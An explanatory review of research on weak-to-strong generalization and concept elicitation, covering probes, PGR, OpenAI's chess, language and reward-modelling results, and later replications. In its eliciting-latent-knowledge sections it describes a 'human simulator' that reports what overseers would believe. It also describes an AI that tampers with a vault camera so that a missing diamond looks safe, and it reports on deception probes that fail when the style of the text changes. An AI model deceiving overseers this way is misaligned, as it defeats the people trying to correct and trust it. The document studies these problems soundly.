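# Whether scaling trends in today's models show that superhuman models can be pointed at human concepts

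## The question and how concept elicitation is measured

Concept elicitation means getting a trained AI model to apply a concept it has already learned. A large language model is first pretrained to predict huge amounts of text, and in the process it learns a good deal about matters people care about, such as whether a sentence is true or whether an answer helps the person who asked. Several proposals in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, rely on this. In these proposals, people label examples they can judge, the labels pick out the right concept inside the model, and the model then applies it where people cannot judge.

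Several experiments have found that pointing models at human concepts gets easier as the models grow. Nearly all of them used questions whose answers people already knew. It is much less clear whether their results are a reason to expect success with superhuman models, meaning models better than the best people at a given task. That depends partly on what the experiments measured.

### Teaching a concept and pointing at one

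*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI paper, describes a hypothetical assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. No reviewer could read it all and say whether it does what the user asked. Suppose the developers want a classifier to answer that question, and they have a set of short programs for which programmers have already answered it yes or no.

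If the model has no concept of a program fitting a request, it has to learn one from the labels. These would need to cover the many ways programs go wrong and include long programs, since a concept learned from fifty-line scripts may not generalize to programs with a million lines. Nobody can supply those labels, so developers can't teach the model the concept in the cases where they wanted its help.

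If the model already represents the concept, so that its internal activity differs in some regular way between programs that do the job and programs that don't, the labels only have to indicate which of the model's many distinctions the developers mean. Concept-pointing means using labels or examples to pick out a concept a model already represents, instead of teaching it a new one. Burns and colleagues hope this will work because, they argue, a model that can write complicated code should have some grasp of whether the code does what the user wanted, so the supervisor needs only to "elicit what the strong model already knows". *A transfer learning framework for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) similarly treats the problem as one of transferring a latent concept to a strong pretrained model, and proves that this can work.

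In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) measure the difference between teaching and pointing in bits. They encode each training label in turn, using the model's predictions just before it learns from that label, and add up the code lengths. Then they subtract the number of bits needed to encode the same number of fresh labels with the finished model. The remainder, called the excess description length, is how much generally useful information the model learned from its training labels.

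One of their toy cases shows why pointing can take so few examples. A learner holds *m* candidate rules, all equally likely, so its uncertainty is log₂ *m* bits, or 10 bits for 1,024 rules. If only the correct rule gives the right label on some example, that one label removes all 10 bits of uncertainty, even though a yes-or-no label seems able to carry only one. Experiments with fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) are consistent with this. *Bits That Count*, an empirical study that uses the same measure, found that a few bits in a single example were often enough to elicit a large share of a model's best performance, while teaching to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more bits. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead counts parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and found that training just 10 to 100 randomly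 chosen ones closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

Developers cannot tell from a poor score before training whether a model has a latent ability or lacks it. Donoway and colleagues point out that the two cases can look identical at that stage. A few examples are also enough only if the candidate rules disagree about them. If two rules give the same label to every program short enough to mark, marking more of those programs will not help distinguish the rules.

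A model can also have a concept that nothing in the task points to. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, presents a method that uses no human labels and searches for a set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another. To show the method's limits, they built a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because although a language model can surely tell whether a poem mentions the sun, nothing in a request for the better poem indicates that this is the criterion.

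### Probes and AUROC

One way to find out whether a model represents a concept is to look inside it. As a network processes an input, each layer computes a long list of numbers, its activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from those activations. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of them:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here the h's are the activations, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. For the code example, researchers would run the marked programs through the model, record the activations, and fit the weights so that programs that do what the user asked score high and the others score low. The model itself doesn't change. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares its probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places in the network at once.

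A probe can decode a property with high accuracy even if the model does not use that property, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks. A stronger test is to push the activations along the direction the probe found and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, if a probe gives scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 to three programs that do what the user asked, and 0.7 and 0.3 to two that do not, there are six ways to pair one program of each kind. The program that does what the user asked scores higher in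 five of those pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

AUROC measures only ranking. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to validation measures for image analysis, warns that when positive cases are rare, AUROC can be high even if most alarms are false. Suppose one program in a thousand contains a hidden fault, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the sound programs. Its AUROC could well be above 0.9, but in 100,000 programs it would raise 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones.

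The choice of test cases can also change the apparent scaling trend. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports on probes that separate deceptive from honest text in Gemma 3, a family of Google models. On the standard test, the AUROC at the best layer was 0.999 or higher at every size from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. When the researchers varied the style of the text, the average AUROC was 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485, slightly worse than guessing, for the 27-billion-parameter model.

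### Performance gap recovered

Other experiments train the model itself. Burns and colleagues wanted to study people supervising a model more capable than they are. That is hard to arrange, so they used a small model as the supervisor instead. They followed three steps for each task.

1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels, measured its score, and had it label new examples, mistakes included. This is the weak supervisor, the less capable labeller. In other experiments it may be a person.
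2. They fine-tuned a larger pretrained model on the weak supervisor's labels. This is the strong student.
3. They fine-tuned the larger model again from its pretrained state, this time on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling that the student closes:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

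Suppose the small model judges 60% of programs correctly, and the large model reaches 75% after training on the small model's labels and 80% after training on correct labels. Then PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 15/20 = 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the large model does no better than the small one, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would if every label had been correct.

PGR can also drop below zero. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) studies supervisors that learn from one kind of data and then label another. The student did worse than the supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption. In the example above, a student at 57% would have a PGR of −0.15.

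Because PGR is a ratio, the same value can correspond to different amounts of error. At a PGR of 0.75, the student falls 5 points short of the ceiling if the gap is 20 points wide, and 10 points short if it is 40. When the gap is narrow, say from 78% to 80%, a one-point change in the student's score moves PGR by 0.5. So a PGR curve that climbs with model size is hard to interpret without the three scores used to compute it.

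A worse difficulty is that PGR cannot be measured on tasks that superhuman models solve and people cannot evaluate. Experimenters need correct labels both to find the ceiling in the denominator and to score the student, and Burns and colleagues acknowledge that nobody will have such labels for those tasks.

### Superhuman at what?

A model is superhuman only at particular tasks. Chess programs passed the best human players long ago but could do nothing else. Language models also surpass people at some tasks. Wen and colleagues showed five annotators pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had them pick the man's. The annotators were right about 60% of the time, while a language model reached 80% with the label-free method, as good as with correct labels. Five annotators are hardly the best people at this task, so the result only suggests that the model is better than the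 best humans. Although people judged poorly, the researchers could grade the answers because the bloggers had stated their gender.

Such records are the exception. Most curves that show elicitation improving with model size come from tasks that people can mark. Extending such a curve to a larger model on the same sort of question, such as judging fifty-line scripts, changes only the model's size and carries the ordinary risks of extrapolation. If the larger model judges million-line programs instead, the extrapolation also goes beyond what people can supervise, because nobody can give the model correct labels or check its verdicts.

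Burns and colleagues at OpenAI also worry about pretraining leakage, the help a student model gets from having already seen human-level answers in its pretraining text. Forums and textbooks often discuss whether a short script does its job, but they contain no expert verdicts on programs that no expert can understand. Part of what makes elicitation easy for short scripts may therefore be missing for those programs. The researchers list as an open question whether scaling laws, the regular relations between a model's size and its performance, allow anyone to extrapolate these errors over many orders of magnitude.

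### Four premises

The argument for extrapolating anyway needs four premises. For the concept of a program doing what its user asked, they are these:

1. The model still represents the concept for programs that no person could assess.
2. The representation stays easy to read, whether by a probe or by light fine-tuning.
3. Labels from the range that people can judge select this concept, and not a rival that agrees with it throughout that range.
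4. The trend that experimenters measured within that range does not change shape beyond it.

Each of them can fail alone, and the failure need not show up in any score from the human range.

A model could lack any representation of a human concept in more complex cases. It might learn from programmers' discussions what it means for a short script to do its job, but never learn anything comparable for a million-line program, even one it wrote itself, because its training didn't require it. In that case, better labels and probes could not elicit the concept.

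Alternatively, the information could be present but hard to extract. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion beside a printout of raw image data. The printout holds more information, but only the photograph would help someone in the lion's path. They also measured how well probes could name the object in a picture from the layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier. The error rate was 99% at the input and 31% at the last block of layers. Later layers cannot contain more information about the picture than the input does, so they must have made the information easier to read. In language models, some information remains hard for linear probes to read even at the final layer, and even on questions that people can answer. Using correct labels for both methods, Burns and colleagues got 72% average accuracy from linear probes on the final layer and 82% from fine-tuning.

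Theorists have focused most on the premise about selection. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, an Alignment Research Center report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), considers a model that learns to answer questions from cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answers. The model could become a direct translator, which puts what it has worked out into human terms, or a human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude. If people make no mistakes on the training cases, both give the same answers there and so have the same training loss, and Christiano and colleagues see no obvious way to tell which one training would produce. How much this matters in practice depends on whether superhuman models will represent what is true separately from what people believe.

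The trend varies by task even where experimenters can measure it. In OpenAI's experiments, PGR rose with the size of the student on language tasks but fell on chess puzzles. In a 2025 Alignment Forum post titled *weak to strong generalization*, Abram Demski expects the effect to break down at some gap between supervisor and student, when the student becomes able to copy the supervisor outright. Demski also thinks that the usual explanation, in its current form, cannot apply to superhuman performance, because it depends on something close to the desired behaviour already being in the pretraining text. Demski thinks some success above human level could still be possible, but it would have to come from the way such networks generalise by themselves, not from human patterns they had absorbed.

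## OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments on language, chess and reward modelling

In December 2023, Burns and colleagues released the paper that began the practice of training a large model on a small model's labels and reporting PGR. They used base models, which have only been pretrained, from the same family as GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. The models shared an architecture and a pretraining dataset, but the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest. This range let the researchers pair many supervisors with many students and plot how PGR changed with the size of each.

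For the language tasks, OpenAI converted 22 public datasets, covering topics such as science, moral judgement and the sentiment of a sentence, into yes-or-no questions. The two answers were about equally common in each dataset, so guessing scores 50%. For chess, OpenAI used puzzles from the website Lichess. The model read the moves of a game up to a given position and had to write the best next move.

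The remaining task was reward modelling. A reward model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of aligning models at the time, developers use the reward model's scores to train the chatbot. OpenAI used its own dataset of people's comparisons of ChatGPT replies.

### How PGR changed with student size

When people supervise more and more capable models, the supervisor stays much the same while the student grows. So the curve to look at is PGR against student size for a given supervisor. It behaved differently on each task. (Researchers usually give PGR as a percentage, so 0.5 is 50%.)

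On the language datasets, the median performance gap recovered (PGR) rose with the size of both the student and the supervisor. Students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was very small and the student had many orders of magnitude more compute. For the largest students, PGR was often above 50%.

On chess, PGR fell as the student grew. It could exceed 40% when the student was only a little larger than its supervisor. With the smallest supervisors, PGR was close to zero and the students' accuracy barely changed with size. Some large students trained on labels from very weak supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same pretrained model did without fine-tuning.

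In reward modelling, the performance gap recovered (PGR) was usually about 10% and almost never passed 20%, even when the supervisor and student were close in size. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

### The confidence loss

Fine-tuning on weak labels rewards the student for agreeing with the supervisor, including where the supervisor is wrong. The researchers' remedy was to reward the student partly for agreeing with itself. In place of the supervisor's probability, the student's training target became a mixture:

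target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own verdict

The student's verdict counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Its weight in the training target, α, rose from zero over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. Suppose the supervisor gives a probability of 0.3 that a program works, while a large student leans towards yes. Ordinary training would pull the student towards 0.3. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student can keep its answer. To stop the student from drifting into saying yes to everything, the researchers set the cut-off between yes and no so that exactly half of each batch counted as yes. This requires knowing roughly how common each answer is, and they considered it practical only for tasks with few possible answers.

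With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students. It also helped little, or did harm, when the supervisor and student were close in size, and on datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels. The loss strengthens whichever answer the student already gives more probability, right or wrong, and on these datasets that answer was usually right.

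Burns and colleagues repeatedly checked their methods against correct labels during development, so they could have tailored the methods to the test. To guard against this, they held out the full GPT-4 model and about half of the language tasks throughout the project, and tuned their settings only on smaller models and eight datasets. The result of nearly 80% therefore came from a larger model than any they had tuned on. This is the closest the paper comes to a successful prediction about a larger model, but it concerns questions that people can answer.

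EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, repeated the experiment with the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 as the supervisor and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the student. It used 25 datasets, most of them OpenAI's. On four of these, the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model all scored an AUROC above 0.999, which left no gap to recover. PGR was above zero on all the other 21. The basic effect is therefore not limited to OpenAI's models, but a single pair of models cannot show how PGR changes with size.

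The confidence loss did less well in the replication. It beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). This is consistent with OpenAI's result, because EleutherAI estimates that OpenAI's curves also show little benefit for models of roughly these sizes. EleutherAI also tried several other methods, such as training a fresh student on the first student's labels and using probes to find and remove bad labels, but none helped consistently.

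The evidence from reward models is no better. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested the confidence loss on six public datasets of human and AI preferences, using two families of open models. The loss improved on ordinary training in six of the twelve combinations and did worse in the other six.

A developer would therefore need to know in advance whether the confidence loss suits the task and the model. EleutherAI argues that people supervising superhuman models will need a "validation set", a source of correct answers more reliable than ordinary human labels, to check whether a model has generalised as they hoped. They would not have one for tasks beyond human judgement.

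### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

On chess, the students did well across small gaps in model size and badly across large ones, so the researchers tried bootstrapping, which crosses a large gap in small steps. The smallest model labelled puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which labelled new puzzles for a larger one still. This second intermediate model then labelled puzzles for the final student. With bootstrapping, accuracy kept rising as the gap widened, whereas with direct training it levelled off.

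In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping improved results only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues found this unsurprising, since PGR on those tasks did not fall as the gap between supervisor and student widened, so taking smaller steps could not help much.

Reward modelling results also improved when the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations and replies, without telling it which replies people had preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even against a ceiling model that had the same extra training. When they also stopped training at the point where the student scored best on correct labels, PGR reached about 30–40%. They called this early stopping cheating because it requires the correct labels.

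Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, later improved bootstrapping on chess by discarding bad labels at each step. They trained a small network to estimate from the supervisor's activations whether each label was correct, and kept only the labels with the highest estimates. They bootstrapped from a Qwen3 supervisor with 0.6 billion parameters to a Qwen3 student with 14 billion. Without the filter, the final student scored 38.1% with direct training and 39.1% with bootstrapping. The filter raised these scores to 44.1% and 48.2%.

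Both filtered scores beat the 40.0% that the same model reached with correct labels, so the "strong ceiling" in the PGR formula isn't an upper limit. Most of the advantage seems to come from the choice of puzzles. The filter favoured easier ones, and when the researchers replaced the supervisor's moves on those puzzles with the official solutions, the directly trained student's score hardly changed (43.6% against 44.1%).

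But the filter has to learn from correct labels. In the chess experiment, these came from the same collection of puzzles. For general-knowledge questions, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on one set of multiple-choice questions. It worked on others, but less well on a different kind of task. The approach could therefore extend a supply of trustworthy labels to similar questions, but would not provide labels for a kind of task that nobody can mark.

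### What a change in PGR can hide

PGR can fall even when students get better. In the earlier example, a supervisor at 60%, a student at 75% and a ceiling of 80% gave a PGR of 0.75. If a larger student with the same supervisor scores 78% and has a ceiling of 95%, its PGR is 18/35, or about 0.51. The larger student scores 17 points below what it could with correct labels, compared with 5 points for the smaller one.

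In a side experiment by Burns and colleagues on recognising objects in photographs, the stronger of two students was more accurate but had a lower performance gap recovered (PGR). The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with an accuracy of 56.6%. The weaker student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of about 58%. The stronger one reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of about 42%.

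Whether accuracy or the shortfall matters more depends on the use. A tool for checking programs should make as few mistakes as possible, whatever the student's ceiling. The shortfall matters more if the worry is that a model can recognise problems but doesn't report them, because it measures the ability that training on the labels didn't bring out. In that case, a falling PGR is a bad sign even when accuracy rises.

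PGR can also rise simply because no model can score above 100%. Once the ceiling gets close to that limit, it has little room to improve, so even a slow improvement in the student will raise PGR. This could explain some of the upward trend on easy language datasets.

Another problem with PGR is that it measures gains from the supervisor's score and ignores how well the student did before it saw any of the supervisor's labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure the student's improvement from weak labels as a share of its improvement from correct labels. Both measures can be calculated from their scores on general-knowledge questions. The table uses results from ordinary training, without the filter. The supervisors, which were not fine-tuned, scored 43.1% (OLMo2 1B) and 52.6% (Qwen3 0.6B).

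| Student | Before training | Trained on weak labels | Trained on correct labels | PGR | Share of training gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 7B | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.8% | 85% | 48% |
| OLMo2 13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 81.2% | 83% | 12% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 69.1% | 74.0% | 74.8% | 96% | 86% |
| Qwen3 4B | 72.0% | 78.5% | 80.6% | 93% | 76% |
| Qwen3 8B | 77.3% | 83.8% | 85.2% | 96% | 82% |
| Qwen3 14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.0% | 97% | 87% |

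OLMo2 13B has a high PGR, 83%, but the weak labels improved it by less than one point, when correct labels would have improved it by more than seven. Almost all of its lead over the supervisor existed before training. The gain from weak labels does not collapse in this way for the Qwen3 models, so the effect depends on model family as well as size.

The same could be true of OpenAI's language results. Burns and colleagues found that their largest models did about as well on many of the language tasks when given five correct examples in a prompt as they did after fine-tuning. A large student can do such tasks with little help from the supervisor, so a high PGR is weak evidence that labels can point it at a concept that is harder to elicit.

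### Wider gaps in later experiments

Work from 2025 and 2026 does not show a consistent relationship between PGR and the size of the gap. On chess, the scores that Uzunoğlu and colleagues report for unfiltered labels do not show the decline OpenAI found. With the Qwen3 supervisor, PGR is 94% for the 1.7-billion-parameter student, 68% at 4 billion, 89% at 8 billion and 95% at 14 billion. In the OLMo2 family, it is 35% at 7 billion and 38% at 13 billion. But the largest of these students had only about 23 times as many parameters as its supervisor, a much narrower range than OpenAI's, and the decline may appear only across wider gaps.

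Other measures of improvement do get worse as the gap widens. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), which trains chat models to give better replies, a 7-billion-parameter student improved more with a supervisor of its own size than with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Larger students still gained more overall. A 7-billion-parameter student with a 3-billion-parameter supervisor improved more than a 3-billion-parameter student with a 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) studies pretraining in which students learn partly from another model's predictions. Every smaller teacher made the largest student, with 8 billion parameters, worse at predicting familiar kinds of text, although smaller teachers could still help students on unfamiliar text and on later tasks.

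Size may also be the wrong way to measure the gap between student and supervisor. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained 12 pairs of open models on 15 language datasets and compared each pair's answers, correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors. The researchers think this is because the two models know different things, which the student can combine. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If both findings hold, two advanced models could gain less from each other than two early models the same distance apart in size. A human supervisor might differ from a model in more useful ways, but the experiment didn't include human supervisors.

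PGR also depends on the number of labels. According to *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a student larger than its teacher outperforms the teacher only when teacher-labelled data is limited. With enough data, the student's errors increase again until it matches the teacher, which would reduce PGR to zero. A curve of PGR against model size therefore holds only for roughly the number of labels used in the experiments.

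The effect also doesn't have to grow smoothly. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), Yao, Wang and colleagues tested hundreds of checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in its pretraining) from the open Pythia and OLMo families. Checkpoints could outperform their supervisors only later in pretraining, after a fairly sharp transition. The transition coincided with concepts becoming easier to read with linear probes. A line fitted to the early checkpoints would not have predicted this improvement.

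### Which trend to extrapolate

Reward modelling is the closest of OpenAI's tasks to what developers do when they align a model, because the labels record what people want and the reward model then shapes another model's behaviour. The reward-modelling curve is therefore the best starting point for extrapolating from the 2023 results to the alignment of superhuman models. It was low and did not clearly improve with size. The rising language curve is a better guide to tasks that a large model can almost do already. The chess curve shows that the direction of the trend can change with the task.

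The 10% figure may not carry over to other data. When Le and colleagues trained reward models on public preferences, ordinary training gave PGRs from 32% to 146% in the Llama family and from −89% to about 1,000% in the Qwen family. The extreme values come from tiny gaps between the supervisor and a student trained on correct labels. In the 1,000% case, that gap was less than 0.1 points, while the student trained on the supervisor's labels beat the supervisor by 0.82 points. The Llama students were 1 to 5 points more accurate than their supervisors, while the Qwen students ranged from 3 points worse to 1.5 points better. Each family had only one size of student, so these results can't establish a rising curve in place of OpenAI's.

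The results suggest that more is lost in carrying a human concept over to new material than in learning it from an imperfect supervisor. On new examples from the dataset they had learned from, ordinary students fell an average of 1.01 points short of the ceiling. On other datasets about the same broad quality, helpfulness or harmlessness, they fell 6.37 points short. The researchers estimate that weak labels accounted for only 1.15 points of that gap, and that the rest would have remained even if every training label had been correct.

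OpenAI's plan for aligning superhuman models assumed that the first ones able to do alignment research would be only moderately superhuman. Burns and colleagues suggest that the supervisor and student might then be at most about four orders of magnitude apart in effective compute, a gap their experiments covered. But nobody knows how much model compute a human supervisor would correspond to. The gap between a human and a model would also differ in kind from the gap between two models, because people can label only the easier cases.

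The researchers tested that difference separately on chess by training models on correct answers to easy puzzles. The models improved on the test set overall, but on puzzles rated 2000 or above, which are hard for most players, they did about as well as they had without fine-tuning, or slightly worse. On the language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well, but the researchers defined an easy example by the size of model that could answer it, not by whether people found it easy.

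## Whether strong models copy their supervisor's mistakes

A student can outperform its supervisor only by disagreeing with it on some examples, and ordinary training on weak labels penalises every disagreement. A student that learned to predict its supervisor's labels exactly, mistakes included, would fit the training data perfectly and have a PGR of zero. OpenAI's students mostly did not do this. Their success is a guide to superhuman models only if whatever prevented the copying also applies when the supervisor is a person.

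### The human simulator

Christiano and colleagues explained the problem with an imaginary vault. An AI operates the vault's machinery to protect a diamond, and a part of the AI called the predictor forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might tamper with the camera so that the diamond appears to be there when it is gone. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor has to account for the tampering in some form. The developers therefore add a reporter, a second output of the same network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to answer.

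Suppose the diamond is gone, but a fake picture in front of the camera shows it still in place. A direct translator, which is the desired kind of reporter, answers that the diamond is gone. A human simulator answers that it is safe, because it reports what a person watching the video would conclude.

| Case | What is true | What a person would say | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person judges it correctly | gone | gone | gone |
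| A person makes a mistake | gone | safe | safe |
| Too complicated for people to label | gone | safe | none |

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on cases that people judge correctly, so only the cases that people get wrong can separate them, and the labels on those cases favour the human simulator. If 50 of 1,000 labels are mistaken, the direct translator matches 950 labels and the human simulator matches all 1,000. Developers have no labels for the cases they built the reporter to handle.

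Christiano and colleagues mostly set human mistakes aside. They thought that developers could plausibly remove every mistake from a training set, and that a method good enough to find the direct translator reliably would probably still work despite a few. They were more worried that even perfect labels would not determine which reporter training produces.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a version of each point. In one of their examples, a model learns to judge code from an engineer's verdicts and is later given code with faults too subtle for the engineer to spot. They call an agent robustly capable if it earns the highest possible reward under every change to its environment. If the reward follows the evaluator's best guess, and the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent could learn to predict, then every robustly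 capable agent reports what the evaluator believes. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that reports the evaluator's beliefs, provided the training method doesn't favor some agents over others that do equally well in training.

The theorems don't show how likely this is in practice. They describe what happens when nothing limits how well a student fits the labels. Real training methods favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, and no real network earns the highest possible reward everywhere. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how close actual students come to the case the theorems describe.

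### How much OpenAI's students copied

Burns and colleagues expected that a student with unlimited weak labels would imitate its supervisor perfectly. Their students had limited data but still copied the supervisor to some extent. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy against the correct labels often rose at first and then fell, well before it had finished one pass through the training set. These students had not seen any example twice, so they were picking up regularities in the supervisor's mistakes rather than memorising particular examples, which is what overfitting usually means.

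On the language tasks, stopping when the student did best on correct labels gave a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than training to the end. In reward modelling, it was about 5 points higher. A developer without correct labels could stop when the student agrees best with the weak labels, but on the language tasks this still gave a PGR about 10 points lower than stopping based on correct labels.

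*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) found that students from three families of language models overfit significantly to wrong labels on two mathematical benchmarks. Discarding the wrong labels can leave a poorer set of questions, and students trained on them may do badly on hard problems. The paper's method improves both the labels and the questions, and it raised PGR to as much as 100% for some models. Uzunoğlu and colleagues attribute the remaining gap partly to copied errors and partly to aspects of a task that the supervisor cannot represent and its labels therefore leave out.

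Burns and colleagues also counted how often students gave the same answer as their supervisors. On all three kinds of task, this agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the two must have shared some wrong answers. If a supervisor is right on 60 questions out of 100 and the student agrees with it on 75, at least 15 of the shared answers must be wrong.

Larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less often than smaller students did. The researchers found this surprising, because the larger models had the same training target and more capacity to learn the errors. The confidence loss, which partly rewards a student for agreeing with itself, further reduced agreement with the supervisor, mostly because the student copied fewer mistakes. In a few settings, the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched the labels it had trained on.

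Larger students agree less with their supervisor's errors. Someone hopeful about superhuman models would want to extrapolate this trend, but it is less informative than it looks. When a question has only two possible answers, a student that disagrees with a wrong answer must be right, so falling agreement with the supervisor's errors is the same as rising accuracy on the questions the supervisor gets wrong. We would expect that rise anyway, because larger models are usually more accurate.

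A larger student might copy fewer of its supervisor's mistakes for at least two reasons. It may represent the right answer more clearly, making it harder for weak labels to train it away from that answer. Or, as Burns and colleagues suggest, it may have trouble representing the supervisor's mistakes, at least when there is little fine-tuning data. They cite earlier research in which models had surprising difficulty fitting one another's predictions even with enough capacity. A clearer representation of the right answer could keep helping as models grow, as long as they represent the answers that people lack. Difficulty representing the supervisor's mistakes would only help if human mistakes are as hard for a superhuman model to represent as a small model's mistakes were for GPT-4.

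### Errors that are easy to copy

To see how much the kind of mistake matters, the OpenAI researchers made artificial supervisors that were equally accurate but wrong in different ways.

The simplest experiment used linear probes trained on a mid-sized model's activations for science questions. Each weak supervisor was a probe that used only some of the activations, while its student could use all of them. The student could therefore reproduce its supervisor exactly by giving the extra activations a weight of zero. The students did little better than their supervisors and agreed with them much more often than the supervisors were right.

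The researchers then took the correct labels and flipped enough of them at random to match those supervisors' accuracy. This time, the students became substantially more accurate than their labels. If a fifth of the labels are wrong at random, about four fifths of the labels in any large group of similar questions are still right, so the answer that fits the group best is the correct one. But if the mistakes all fall on one recognisable group of questions, a student that fits its labels will learn the mistakes.

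They also combined random and systematic mistakes by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor that the student could reproduce exactly. The student recovered roughly the accuracy that this supervisor had before the flips, so it filtered out the random mistakes but kept the systematic ones.

The same thing happened when they fine-tuned whole models. They kept the error rate the same but changed which questions had wrong labels, putting all the errors on the longest questions, for example, or on the ones the ceiling model was least sure about. Generalization varied widely with the type of error. Students quickly learned to be wrong about long questions. When labels were flipped at random, students often kept improving throughout training. When the errors came from a real small model, students often improved for a while and then began to copy the errors.

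In the most extreme test, the researchers made copying trivial by adding the supervisor's verdict to every prompt, in a line such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 under ordinary training. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although a few tasks still showed some benefit.

A superhuman model would have to predict its supervisor's answer, which would not be written in the prompt, and it might predict imperfectly. Even so, the experiment shows that the best result in OpenAI's paper depended on copying being difficult. The confidence loss had greatly helped large students, but it did not protect performance on most tasks once copying was easy.

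Burns and colleagues call this concern imitation saliency, meaning how easily a model can represent and copy its supervisor's judgements, including the mistaken ones. They list it as one of the main differences between their experiments and supervising superhuman models, and say this difference may have inflated their results.

### The misfit bound

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a simple relation between copying and improvement. It applies to tasks in which a model predicts a number, such as how soluble a molecule is. The error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the truth. The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's. Then:

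student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

Suppose the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit after training is 0.10. The student's error is then at most 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. If the student is instead flexible enough to copy the supervisor exactly, training reduces the misfit to zero and the bound rises to 0.30, so no gain is guaranteed. There is no actual gain either, because the two models make identical predictions.

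The proof is geometric. It represents each possible way of making predictions as a point, and the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their predictions. The predictions the student can learn form a region, and training moves the student to the point in that region nearest to the supervisor. If the truth is also in the region, the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth must meet at a right angle or wider. (At a sharper angle, a small step towards the truth would bring the student closer to the supervisor, so it was not at the nearest point.) By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which gives the bound.

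This requires several assumptions:

- The task is to predict numbers, and training minimises squared error.
- The region is convex, so that any weighted average of two functions the student can learn is also one it can learn. This is true if training adjusts only a final linear layer, but not in general if it adjusts the whole network.
- The student is able to represent the truth exactly.
- Training finds the best possible fit to the supervisor, as if there were unlimited weak labels.

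Charikar and colleagues also prove a version in which the student can only approximate the truth and has a limited number of labels. This version adds error terms to the bound, which shrink as the student's representation improves and the number of labels grows. Their proofs do not cover classification, so the theorem does not apply to OpenAI's yes-or-no questions.

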